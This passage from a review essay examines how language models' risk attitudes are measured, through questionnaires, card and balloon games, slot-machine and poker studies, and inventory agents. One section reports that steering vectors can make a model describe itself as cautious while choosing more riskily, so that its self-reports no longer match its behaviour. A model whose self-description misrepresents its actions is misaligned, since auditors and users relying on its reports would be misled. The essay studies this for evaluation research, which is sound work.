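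Students are the most common baseline because they are easy to recruit. Most of the people in the bomb-risk data were at college or high school, which Mei and colleagues list as a limitation. Since older people tend to be more risk-averse, a model may look more cautious when compared with 19-year-olds than with a sample of all adults. A representative sample is the right baseline for claims about people in general, but taxi drivers are a fairer one for a study that asks a model to play taxi drivers.

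Researchers must also choose whether to pay the people they compare with models. The participants in Xi'an had real pay at stake, but the models did not, and Mei and colleagues could only ask the chatbots how they would behave. To test whether a model treats a hypothetical gamble as people do, researchers should give people a hypothetical gamble too. A paid baseline is better for predicting what people do with their own money, but the model's lack of a stake is then one possible reason for its errors.

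Researchers can use published human averages or collect new human data. Published averages cost nothing, but they often come from a different format, and format alone doubled people's scores in the balloon game. They can also come from very few people, such as Tversky and Kahneman's 25 graduate students, whose prices Hartley and colleagues compared with GPT-4o's. New data let researchers give people and models identical instructions, and a model cannot have read the results in training. The foraging study is a reasonable compromise because it reused a large human sample but ran the same task and analysis on the models.

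A human average is a poor baseline for a single model, whatever the sample, because hardly any individual matches it exactly. Reporting where the model falls in the human distribution is more useful. Llama, for example, is at about the thirtieth percentile.

### Whether likeness is the right target

A model's likeness to people matters most when it stands in for them in research. A simulated survey needs all three kinds of likeness, because a policy may depend on how many people are very cautious and on how they would react to a change in risk. Song and colleagues warn that policymakers who relied on models like GPT-4o could overestimate the public's caution and choose overly conservative measures.

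Copying people is harder to defend in a model that makes decisions or gives advice. Such a model should not reproduce the human habit of guessing the less common colour. An adviser should reflect the client's attitude to risk, which may be far from the average. Ge and colleagues compare every model with both people and a player who maximises expected value, which avoids choosing one standard.

Judging a model on the Cambridge Gambling Task depends on whether we look at the points its bets earn or at what those bets would suggest about a person. The researchers call a constant bet of 95% the best strategy, but they also call failing to adjust the bet to the odds a deficiency, because in people it often accompanies addiction and depression. A person who stakes nearly everything at 6:4 may well have a problem. But the prompt told the models to maximise their points, and betting 95% does that.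 It seems a mistake to apply the clinical interpretation to a model, or to trust the model with someone's savings because it scored well.

A model with an average attitude to risk would still serve the most cautious and the boldest people badly if it made the same choice for everyone. Mei and colleagues find GPT-4's consistency attractive because it makes decisions predictable, but they worry about a loss of diversity when one chatbot deals with huge numbers of people. A University of Michigan article by Wadley on the same research names product design, policymaking and education as areas where the range of human preferences is crucial.

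## Whether a model's account of itself matches its choices

To measure risk-taking with a task, an evaluator has to write the game, run it many times and work out what the score means. A questionnaire is much quicker, and it covers areas such as health and ethics that balloon and card games don't. Developers also use descriptions of character to control a model. Kocielnik and colleagues point out in their steering study that telling a model once to "be risk-averse" takes less work than writing a separate policy for every task.

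Both uses assume that the same disposition governs how a model describes itself and how it acts. In people, this assumption holds poorly for risk, since questionnaires and behavioural tasks barely correlate. It has some support in models. Among the 50 models that Ouyang and colleagues tested, those that more often described themselves as risk-loving took more risk in some tasks.

### DOSPERT and a scale for ethical risks

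In *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues gave twelve models a 50-item version of DOSPERT, with ten items for each of five areas of life. Answers ranged from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The researchers expressed each score as a percentage of the maximum, so the lowest possible score is 20%.

Six of the models answered the whole questionnaire five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most cautious, always scored between 38 and 40, and Llama 3.2-3b, the least cautious, between 58 and 64. The only ranges that overlapped were those of ERNIE 3.5 and moonshot-v1. Every run used the same prompt, so rewording it might still change the scores.

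Most models scored at or near the minimum on the ethical items, so those items showed little difference between them. Zeng and colleagues therefore developed a longer questionnaire, the Ethical Decision-Making Risk Attitude Scale (EDRAS). They used language models to help write its 106 statements, which describe offences from minor to severe. Of these, 41 are about dishonesty, 30 about breaking rules, 21 about offending others, 9 about behaviour in public places and 5 about infidelity. Answers run from 1 to 7, so the lowest possible score is 14.3%. The table gives the results for the nine models that were given both questionnaires.

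| Model | Social | Recreational | Financial | Health | Ethical | DOSPERT total | EDRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 | 52 | 36 | 20 | 20 | 38.4 | refused |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66 | 66 | 46 | 28 | 22 | 45.6 | 16.2 |
| GLM-4-9b | 62 | 70 | 48 | 28 | 22 | 46.0 | 39.1 |
| ERNIE 3.5 | 68 | 68 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 47.2 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 78 | 60 | 32 | 22 | 52.0 | 22.2 |
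| Vicuna-7b | 70 | 74 | 52 | 46 | 28 | 52.0 | 43.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72 | 82 | 64 | 36 | 22 | 55.2 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 60 | 74 | 78 | 44 | 26 | 56.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.2-3b | 68 | 80 | 80 | 52 | 26 | 61.2 | 36.3 |

Zeng and colleagues describe these as "risk personalities", but the models rank differently on the two questionnaires. GPT-3.5 Turbo was one of the boldest on DOSPERT and one of the strictest on EDRAS, while GLM-4-9b was the reverse. Across the eight models that answered both, the rankings correlate at only about 0.2, but at about 0.6 if we compare EDRAS with DOSPERT's ethical items alone, as we would expect if attitudes differ from one area of life to another. The researchers also suggest a link between a model's size and its ethical safeguards, because the small open models had the highest EDRAS scores. But those models come from different developers, so the cause could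 be their training.

Scores changed a lot when the prompt gave the model a role. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16.2 on EDRAS as itself, 43.5 as an artist and 15.4 as someone with a doctorate, a wider range than that between the eight models. Zeng and colleagues used these roles to reveal stereotypes, and the results suggest that the models associate less education with lower morals. The results also show that questionnaire scores, like task scores, can depend on the prompt.

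It is also unclear what many of the answers describe, because DOSPERT includes questions about things a language model cannot do, such as smoking a pack of cigarettes a day or chasing a tornado by car. The researchers argue that a model with a high ethical-risk score may be more likely to produce unethical text. This is plausible but untested, because they gave the models no behavioural task.

### Big Five profiles and card choices

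*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour. Twelve instruction-tuned models answered a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and working towards goals. The models also did the Columbia Card Task and tests of stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). The researchers ran everything three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

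The questionnaire results looked sound on their own. In six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned versions' answers varied 40% less on the Big Five and 45% less on self-regulation. The tuned versions' traits also correlated much as they do in people. For example, self-regulation was higher in more conscientious profiles and lower in more neurotic ones.

The answers nevertheless predicted behaviour poorly. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only the largest Qwen model, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

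Han and colleagues then gave the models personas with strong self-regulation, which in people is associated with taking fewer risks. The questionnaire answers changed enough that a statistical model could use them to predict whether the prompt contained a persona. The number of cards turned did not reliably predict this for any of the three ways of writing the persona.

Personas can affect risky choices, and in the foraging study they changed Llama's choices a great deal. But those personas described an attitude to risk, whereas Han and colleagues' personas described self-control, which is only loosely related to risk-taking in people. A model could play a disciplined person correctly and still turn 12 cards, especially if it calculated the best number from the odds in the prompt.

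### Stated intentions and card choices

Broad traits predict specific behaviour poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so the mismatch might come from using the Big Five and not from the models. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested this by asking about specific intentions instead. The theory of planned behaviour, a standard theory in social psychology, holds that the best predictor of an action is the intention to do that action in that setting. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

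Eleven models rated how far they intended to follow a loss-averse or gain-seeking strategy in the card game, and then played it. The game took place either in the same conversation as the questions or in a new one with no record of the answers. The researchers varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and calculated the correlation between intention and behaviour within each model. They did the same for honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias. The table gives the averages across models.

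| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia Card Task | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

(The honesty figures use the model's attitude to the behaviour instead of its intention. The negative figures mean that stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers.)

The specific questions predicted behaviour better than the Big Five, whose highest correlation with risk-taking, honesty or sycophancy was 0.07. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, Kocielnik and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.40 across those three tasks, which they describe as human-level. The honesty result raised that average considerably. For risk-taking the correlation was 0.22, so stated intentions accounted for about 5% of the variation in the number of cards turned.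 In separate conversations they accounted for about 1%.

Models' accounts of themselves match their choices more closely within a conversation partly because the questions can influence how the models play. A model that has just read several statements about a gain-seeking strategy may treat them as a hint. The evidence for this influence is strongest for sycophancy, where the models' behaviour with the questions in view was unrelated to their behaviour without them. It is much weaker for the card task, because the fall from 0.22 to 0.12 could easily be chance.

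Noise also limits how strongly stated intentions could correlate with behaviour in the card task. The models' stated intentions correlated at only 0.23 between the two versions of the experiment, and the number of cards they turned at 0.41. If we treat these figures as reliabilities, the highest correlation we could expect between intention and behaviour is √(0.23 × 0.41), or about 0.31. The observed 0.12 is still low, but less so when compared with 0.31 than with 1.

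A deeper problem with looking for these correlations within one model is that changing the seed or the temperature isn't supposed to change the model's attitude to risk. If a single, fixed attitude governed both its self-reports and its choices, both would vary only by chance from one setting to the next, and the correlation between them would be about zero. The low correlations therefore show that self-reports don't track small shifts in one model's behaviour, but a cautious model might still describe itself as cautious.

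Comparing models with one another is a better test of whether self-reports match behaviour, and the results are more favourable. Kocielnik and colleagues report that differences between models' self-reports correspond to differences in their behaviour, and they consider questionnaires useful for choosing between models. This agrees with Ouyang and colleagues' finding. An evaluator might therefore use a questionnaire to pick the more cautious of two models, but not to predict how either will behave after a change to its prompt.

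The researchers also replaced the random settings with 30 personas, chosen to vary in age, occupation and personality, which should make a model's behaviour differ more between conditions. The personas generally made self-reports more consistent between conversations, but the link between self-reports and card choices stayed about as weak as before.

### Steering a model from the inside

In all these experiments the questionnaire and the game are different texts, so a mismatch could arise simply because each puts the model in a different state. In October 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by changing the model's internal state directly, in the same way for the questionnaire and the game.

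As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations to push the model's outputs one way. To build one for risk, they can run a model on risk-seeking text and on cautious text, average the activations for each, and subtract one average from the other. They then add the result while the model does something else:

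h′ = h + ασv.

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and σ is how much the model's activations normally vary in that direction. The dose, α, was 1 in the main experiments. The researchers ran each test with the vector added and again with it subtracted, then measured the difference between the two scores.

The researchers built vectors in nine ways, from four kinds of material. Two methods contrasted instructions for the game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible", with instructions to be careful. Three used descriptions of a risk-taking person, such as someone who goes skydiving or buys volatile stocks. Two used Big Five profiles typical of risk-takers (open, outgoing, careless, disagreeable and calm), which never mention risk. The last two used no description, and instead compared the model's activations on game boards where it turned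 many cards with its activations on boards where it turned few.

The four models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. The researchers measured behaviour with the versions of the Columbia Card Task and the BART in which the player names a number in advance, and self-report with DOSPERT and a 44-item Big Five inventory. They combined the five traits into one score, adding openness and extraversion and subtracting the other three.

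Adding almost any large vector changes a model's outputs a little, so the researchers also tested random vectors and used the spread of their effects as the unit of measurement. They counted a steering vector as working only if it moved the outputs in the intended direction and its effect was more than 3.5 units from the random average. They repeated each test under 20 conditions, which varied the wording of the source material, the layers they steered and an unrelated role in the prompt.

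### Different vectors for words and choices

Each case in the table is one vector tested on one model with one task or questionnaire. The vectors from instructions and from the model's own choices each had a card version and a balloon version, and the behaviour columns show how each version did on its own game.

| Source of the vector | Behaviour: cases that worked | Behaviour: median effect | Self-report: cases that worked | Self-report: median effect |
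|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers and Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 31 of 40 | 6.6 and 8.9 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | few | 1.8 |
| Instructions for the game | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 33.4 (DOSPERT), 6.9 (Big Five) |

Vectors from descriptions of a person made the models describe themselves as bolder but barely changed their choices, while vectors from the models' own choices made them choose more boldly with little effect on how they described themselves. Raising the dose as far as 8 did not close the gap between self-description and behaviour. The description vectors' average effect on behaviour never exceeded 1.3 units, and at higher doses some of them made Qwen turn fewer cards instead of more.

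The vectors from the models' own choices unsurprisingly changed those choices, since the researchers built them from whatever distinguishes boards where the model turns many cards. It is more informative that these vectors barely altered what the models said about themselves, even though they changed play about seven times as much as the instructions did.

The instructions seem to be an exception, because they affected both. But "as many cards as possible" encourages large numbers as well as risk, and a model pushed towards large numbers will name more cards whatever its risk preference. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve further vectors for such shortcuts, including quantities, task wording and answer format, and removed their components from the steering vectors. Only 32% of the instructions' effect on behaviour remained, compared with 74% for the vectors from the model's own choices.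 This correction may go too far, since players in both games take more risk by naming a larger number. The researchers acknowledge that the quantity cues may be part of the intended strategy.

The vectors for self-report and for behaviour also pointed in largely unrelated directions. When the researchers removed everything the behaviour vectors shared with the self-report vectors, the behaviour vectors kept over 90% of their effect on behaviour. The two kinds of output may still share some later processing, because blocking the same directions throughout the model, rather than only in the added vector, weakened the effects much more. But this blocking may only have disrupted processing that the model needs to give any answer.

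Because the two sets of vectors are nearly independent, the researchers could combine a vector from each. When both vectors pushed in the same direction, self-report and behaviour moved together in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report vector, self-report and behaviour moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. They could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risk. Someone who can only prompt the model can't do this, but anyone with access to its weights could, so auditors have good reason not to rely on a questionnaire alone.

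### What the 7% transfer implies

The researchers next tested whether a vector built from a model's choices in one game also worked in the other game. The table shows the results for one of the two methods, as changes in the log-odds of naming more than half the maximum.

| Vector built from | Effect on the card task | Effect on the BART |
|---|---|---|
| Card choices | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Balloon choices | 0.03 | 1.63 |

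For a model that starts evenly split, a change of 0.85 means going from a 40% to a 60% chance of turning more than half the cards. A change of 0.03 is less than one percentage point. On the other game, the vectors had only 7% of the effect of a vector built for that game, across both methods and all four models (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). The median effect of a vector on its own game was about 42 units, so 7% is roughly 3 units, which is within the range of the random vectors.

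The effect of these vectors is tied to one game. If both games drew on a single internal setting for how much risk to accept, a vector that captured this setting should have made the model both turn more cards and pump the balloon more, but none did. A developer who used such a vector to make a model more careful with cards could not assume that it had also become more careful with balloons.

That does not quite show that the models have no general risk preference. The vectors come from comparing boards on which a model turned many cards with boards on which it turned few. A stable attitude to risk would be the same for both sets of boards, so the subtraction would largely cancel it out. The sets differ in the number of loss cards and the size of the gains and losses. The vector may therefore make the model believe that a board is more favourable, rather than make it more willing to accept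 unfavourable odds. There is no reason for that change in belief to carry over to a balloon.

The descriptions of risk-takers are a fairer test of a general preference, because they mention neither game and contrast bold people with cautious ones. I think their failure in all 40 cases is stronger evidence than the 7%.

It also has an important limit, because the same texts did affect choices somewhat when the researchers used them as ordinary prompts. At a dose of 1, prompts had about 11 times the overall effect of steering. When the prompt described a person, choices accounted for a median of 15% of the total change in choices and self-report, compared with 51% for the game instructions. Describing a character in a prompt therefore has a weak effect on behaviour, even though steering with the matching vector does not.

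### Small models, single answers and an artificial push

The steering results come from four small models because steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies do not provide for their leading systems. Self-description and behaviour might match more closely in larger models. In Han and colleagues' study, the only model that clearly beat chance was one of the largest.

The one-answer versions of both games gave the models no feedback and no chance to reason. The BART results are less reliable than the card task results because so little of the probability fell on valid answers. This affects the 7% figure, which depends on comparing the two games. On the DOSPERT questionnaire, the random vectors' effects were a poor guide to how strongly each model responded, so the averages across models are less reliable.

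Steering can also put a model in a state that no prompt would produce, because it adds a vector at many layers and at every token. If a vector fails, the model might still have a general attitude to risk, represented in a form that a single direction doesn't capture. The experiment shows that steering can change self-report and behaviour separately, but it doesn't show that they are separate whenever the model is used normally.

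Training may be able to connect a model's self-description to its choices. Kocielnik and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which models fine-tuned on risky choices then described themselves as risk-seeking. The model that Wang, Li and Chen trained on risky lotteries did the same, mainly for financial risks. In both cases the researchers fine-tuned the models on many examples of behaviour, without any training on questionnaires.

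## Whether task scores predict behaviour in longer and more realistic settings

A balloon score or a certainty equivalent usually comes from single answers about hypothetical money. A model that trades shares or orders supplies makes many decisions in a row, sees how each one turned out and works towards a goal. A short task could predict this behaviour weakly, if the models that are more cautious in the task are also more cautious on the job, or strongly, if each model is equally cautious in both. In people, most games don't predict behaviour even in the weaker sense.

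### A slot machine that loses money

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each to play a slot machine. Each spin had a 30% chance of paying three times the bet, for an average return of 90 cents per dollar, so a player trying to maximise its expected winnings would stop before the first spin. Every bet was $10 in half the games, and in the other half the model chose a bet from $5 to $100 each round. A game ended when the model stopped or ran out of money.

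The basic prompt gave the balance and the history of the game but not the odds. The researchers tested it with every combination of five additions: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint that a hidden pattern might exist, the size of the payout and the chance of winning. Each model played 3,200 games.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, own bets | Rounds, fixed bets | Rounds, own bets |
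|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.1 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own bets. Part of the gap arises because a player who stakes 10 of 100 dollars each round can't go bankrupt in fewer than ten rounds, and the average fixed-bet game was shorter than that. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison with three of the models. In one group of games, the model had to bet a set maximum every round. In the other, it could bet any amount up to that maximum. Letting the models choose still raised the bankruptcy rate, by 7 percentage points when the maximum was 10 dollars and by 22 to 45 points when it was higher. These games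 included all five extras in the prompt. With the basic prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule.

To find out which freedom mattered, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B one more at a time.

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70 dollars | 2% | $67.8 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model picks one bet, up to 70, and keeps it | 5% | $36.6 | 45% | 1.9 |
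| Model picks every round, up to 70 | 85% | $30.9 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model picks every round, up to 100 | 80% | $31.1 | 100% | 15.1 |

Llama went bankrupt most often under the rules that led to the smallest bets, because under those rules it kept playing. Lee and colleagues conclude that the freedom to choose again after a loss causes the bankruptcies. The prompt is another possible cause, since asking for an amount every round may encourage the model to name one rather than stop. Stopping is also an easier choice under the first rule, because a player who loses 70 dollars would have to stake the remaining 30 to keep playing.

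Lee and colleagues also measured loss chasing, which they defined as the percentage rise in the share of its balance that a model bets after a loss. When models chose their own bet sizes, the average rise was 58%. However, this share can rise even if the bet stays the same. A model that has 100 dollars, bets 20, loses and bets 20 again has gone from betting 20% of its balance to 25%, which counts as a 25% rise. The measure also counts every fall as zero, so a model that varied its bets at random would seem to chase losses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and interpret the measure as exposure to risk after a loss.

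Bankruptcy rates were only 5 to 8 percentage points lower for prompts that included both the payout and the chance of winning than for other prompts with the same number of extras. Rates fell further in a separate test with a 70-dollar maximum, when the researchers told the models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was best. When the models chose their own bets, the bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to zero for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for Llama. These models could evidently act on an expected value when the prompt stated it, but often did not when the prompt gave only the numbers needed to calculate it.

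### Gambles that differ only in variance

A model that goes bankrupt in the slot machine task has kept playing a losing game, but this doesn't show a preference for risk, because the model might have misjudged the odds. The investment game in the same study is a better test of risk preference. In each round, the model could leave with its money or invest in one of three gambles, which had the same expected value but very different spreads of payoffs.

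| Option | Chance of winning | Payout per dollar | Average loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | – | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |
| Low variance | 50% | 1.80 | 10% | 0.90 |
| Middle | 25% | 3.60 | 10% | 1.56 |
| High variance | 10% | 9.00 | 10% | 2.70 |

A model that prefers the last gamble to the first accepts three times the spread for no average gain. The balloon task never offers a choice like this. The figures in the table are for the two open models, Llama and Gemma. For the other four models, Lee and colleagues claim an equal expected loss only for the low-variance and high-variance gambles, which is enough to compare those two gambles.

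The researchers varied the maximum investment, whether the model had to invest all of it, and whether the prompt told the model to set a target, maximise its reward, both or neither. Setting a target nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate across the six models, from about 19% to 36%. It also raised the share of choices for the high-variance gamble from 26–32% to 38–42%. Telling the models to maximise their reward had no clear effect on bankruptcy.

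| Model | Bankrupt without a target | Bankrupt with a target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.6% | 10.9% |

When all three gambles have the same expected loss, the effect is large in the four proprietary models and small in the two open ones. For the open models together, the rise is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval that just includes zero. The figures for how often the two GPT models chose the high-variance gamble are unreliable because many of their replies were cut off before the final decision. Among their complete replies, the share choosing that gamble rose from about 5% to between 20% and 26%, so the direction of the effect seems right.

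A player with a target can have a good reason to choose the more variable gamble. Suppose a player has 10 dollars left and cares only about reaching 90. Staking everything on the high-variance gamble succeeds 10% of the time. The low-variance gamble requires at least four wins and succeeds only about 7% of the time, even with bold bets. A model that took more risk after setting a target may therefore have been following its instructions sensibly.

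This defence is weaker when the model keeps raising its target, because a player who reaches a goal and then sets a higher one in a losing game is no longer taking risks to reach the original goal. The models raised their target during play in 25% to 37% of games with the target instruction and almost never without it, by a strict count that included only goals they stated outright. In the four proprietary models, the difference remained when the researchers counted only increases made after the model had reached its previous target.

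All six models played both games, so the published figures allow a small check of whether the same models take more risk in each. The rank correlation between bankruptcy rates at the slot machine when the models chose their own bets and in the investment game without a target is only about 0.26. This is mainly because Llama went bankrupt most often at the slot machine but second least often in the investment game. Without Llama, the correlation is 0.8, but with only five models this is weak evidence of a shared ranking.

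Differences in information about the odds can't fully explain Llama's reversal, since it went bankrupt in 79% of slot-machine games when it chose its own bets, even when the prompt gave both the payout and the chance of winning. The investment game also listed a sure return of the money next to the gambles and asked for an explanation before each decision, either of which could have made leaving more attractive.

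Lee and colleagues also added directions to the internal activations of the two open models. In both, a direction built from the model's own bold bets at the slot machine made it bet a larger share of its balance there. In Gemma, the same direction made risky choices in the investment game less common, as the researchers had predicted from the angle between the two games' directions. This result is hard to reconcile with a single internal setting for how much risk to accept, as were the results of the earlier steering experiments on cards and balloons.

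### What the word "addiction" claims

Lee and colleagues use "addiction" in the study's title to mean a pattern of behaviour, and they explicitly do not claim that a model feels craving, withdrawal or distress. The models' play resembled three signs that clinicians look for: loss of control over bets, chasing losses and shifting goals. The researchers also used keyword rules to search the models' explanations for phrases about winning money back or being due for a win. Phrases about winning money back became more common in most models when they chose their bets, but nobody checked the keyword rules against human judgement.

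The term overstates the evidence, even as a description of behaviour. A clinician diagnoses a gambling disorder from a pattern that lasts for months and harms the person's life, whereas each of these games started with no record of earlier ones. It would be more accurate to say that some models kept betting in a losing game, especially when the prompt gave them more reasons to continue. When they chose their own bets, the four models with reported figures went bankrupt in 11.5% of games with none of the five additions to the prompt and in 59% with all five.

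### Poker with higher stakes

The models in the gambling study were small or fairly old. Rong and colleagues tested six much newer ones at no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which each player holds two private cards and can bet any amount. Each player started with 1,000 chips. In each hand, two players had to make bets of 5 and 10 chips, called blinds, and the others could fold without losing any chips.

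Two measures summarise play before the shared cards appear. Participation is the share of hands in which a model voluntarily puts in chips, and proactiveness is the share in which it raises. The researchers first filled all six seats with copies of one model and ran 30 sessions of 100 hands. GPT-5.4 had the highest rates, participating in about 45% of hands and raising in 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro participated in only 18% to 23% and raised in 6% to 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro were in between. These differences were larger than the variation between sessions.

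When the six different models played at one table, four of them played much as before. GPT-5.4, already the boldest, played more boldly, and Gemini, the most cautious, played more cautiously. Rong and colleagues then returned to tables of identical models and raised the larger blind in steps from 10 to 50, 100 and 200 chips. The table gives the average change per step, in percentage points, and the share of hands each model won at the mixed table before the increase.

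| Model | Change in participation | Change in proactiveness | Hands won at mixed table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.3 | −0.1 | 8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.2 | −0.8 | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −3.9 | −2.5 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.8 | −3.1 | 19% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.7 | −2.2 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.3 | −3.7 | 31% |

Most models became more cautious as entering a hand cost more, but in different ways. The share of hands Claude entered fell by about 14 points over the three steps. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, and Gemini hardly changed. Most models also played more carefully when only one player started with fewer chips. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less with the smallest stack, and Gemini again stayed the same.

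It is less clear that these differences reflect risk preferences. A model may enter many hands because it overrates its cards or predicts that the others will fold. Higher blinds don't worsen the odds, but they put more of a player's stack at risk. A player who calls the first bet puts in 10 chips for a chance at a pot of 15 with the smallest blinds, and 200 chips, a fifth of the player's stack, for a chance at 300 with the largest. Caution at that point may reflect dislike of risk, but good poker strategy also changes when stacks are short.

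The share of hands won doesn't show which style was better, because it leaves out how much each model lost in the hands it didn't win. The study is good evidence that current models play with recognisably different styles over thousands of hands. However, every session used the same instructions, so the styles might change if the prompt were reworded.

Two of these styles can be loosely compared with results from the drone, triage and investment tasks in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, which tested earlier versions from the same companies. Among the five families in both studies, GPT was the boldest in the short tasks and at poker. Claude was the most cautious in the short tasks but bolder at poker than Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. The difference in versions could explain Claude's change in rank, so the comparison only suggests that the order of models in short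 tasks does not always hold in longer ones.

### An assigned risk profile in an inventory job

Stock managers have to order goods before knowing how much customers will buy. Small changes in what customers buy often cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the supply chain, which is called the bullwhip effect. *A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tested whether models told to be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking would act that way when managing stock over many rounds.

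Only the risk-averse profile clearly changed how the agents behaved. Risk-averse agents tended to hold as much stock as possible, and sharing information greatly reduced the amplification of orders among them. The risk-neutral agents, the risk-seeking agents and those with no profile did not differ significantly in how far they focused on their own profit. An instruction about risk can therefore affect behaviour in a long task, but a developer who asks for a risk-seeking agent may get one that behaves much like an agent with no profile.

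The risk-averse profile may affect behaviour by giving advice about ordering rather than by making the agent averse to risk. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which the risk-averse prompt included instructions to keep more stock and place larger orders early. An agent that did so was only doing as instructed. The risk-seeking prompt called for low stock and the highest reward, which is not the same as a taste for risk.

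It is also unclear which order is the risky one. Suppose a shop buys newspapers for 5 dollars and sells them for 10, unsold copies are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be 50 or 100. Ordering 50 earns a sure 250 dollars. Ordering 100 earns either 500 dollars or nothing, with the same average. A manager who dislikes uncertain profits orders 50, while one who strongly dislikes running out orders 100. The second manager is taking more risk under the payoff-based definition of risk preference, but the prompt just described would label that order risk-averse.

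*Testing the impact of risk attitude on the Bullwhip effect* had human teams play the Beer Game, a supply-chain simulation, and found a larger bullwhip effect in risk-averse teams than in risk-seeking ones. The players furthest up the chain suffered the most. The comparison with models is rough because the players had their own risk attitudes, whereas the models were given theirs in a prompt.

*AIM-Bench* (2025) tested models for common human biases in the newspaper problem and in the Beer Game, a longer task. Models such as GPT-4.1 overcame the bias in the newspaper problem but did poorly at limiting the bullwhip effect in the Beer Game. Good decisions in a simple inventory problem therefore did not guarantee good decisions in a supply chain where each order affects the next. In the newspaper problem, the models also showed no sign of the switch between caution and risk-seeking that prospect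 theory predicts.

### Stated preferences and later actions

Another approach is to ask a model what it prefers and then see what it does. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) treat a link between preferences and behaviour as a precondition for one kind of misalignment, since a model can act on unwanted preferences only if its preferences influence its actions. They study preferences in general, not just risk preferences.

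Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, included risk as one of five categories. They first asked a model which general principle it favoured, such as risk neutrality or risk aversion, using ten wordings of each question. They then offered pairs of options in concrete situations and calculated

D = | P(principle in the situations) − P(principle in general) |.

A model that endorses risk neutrality in 90% of its general answers but follows it in 50% of situations has a deviation, D, of 0.4. The researchers report D, not a correlation between stated and actual preferences. For risk, D averaged 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 reversed completely on one of the six risk questions, with a D of 1, and its average falls to 0.36 without that question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed neutral in 84% of its general answers, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

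A high D is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems. The situations varied in features such as the chance of success, and a cautious person can reasonably accept a gamble when that chance is high enough. The concrete questions were also single choices between A and B, not actions over many steps. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of asking affects the gap between stated and revealed preferences. For example, Claude gave neutral answers, and a method that forced a choice would have assigned it a stated preference that those answers did not express.

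Other studies come closer to real behaviour but don't measure risk. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted models' preferences to their answers to direct questions, then predicted what would happen in the final round of several games. The researchers chose that round because there was nothing left to plan for. The predictions were still wrong, most consistently about how much money the model itself would earn.

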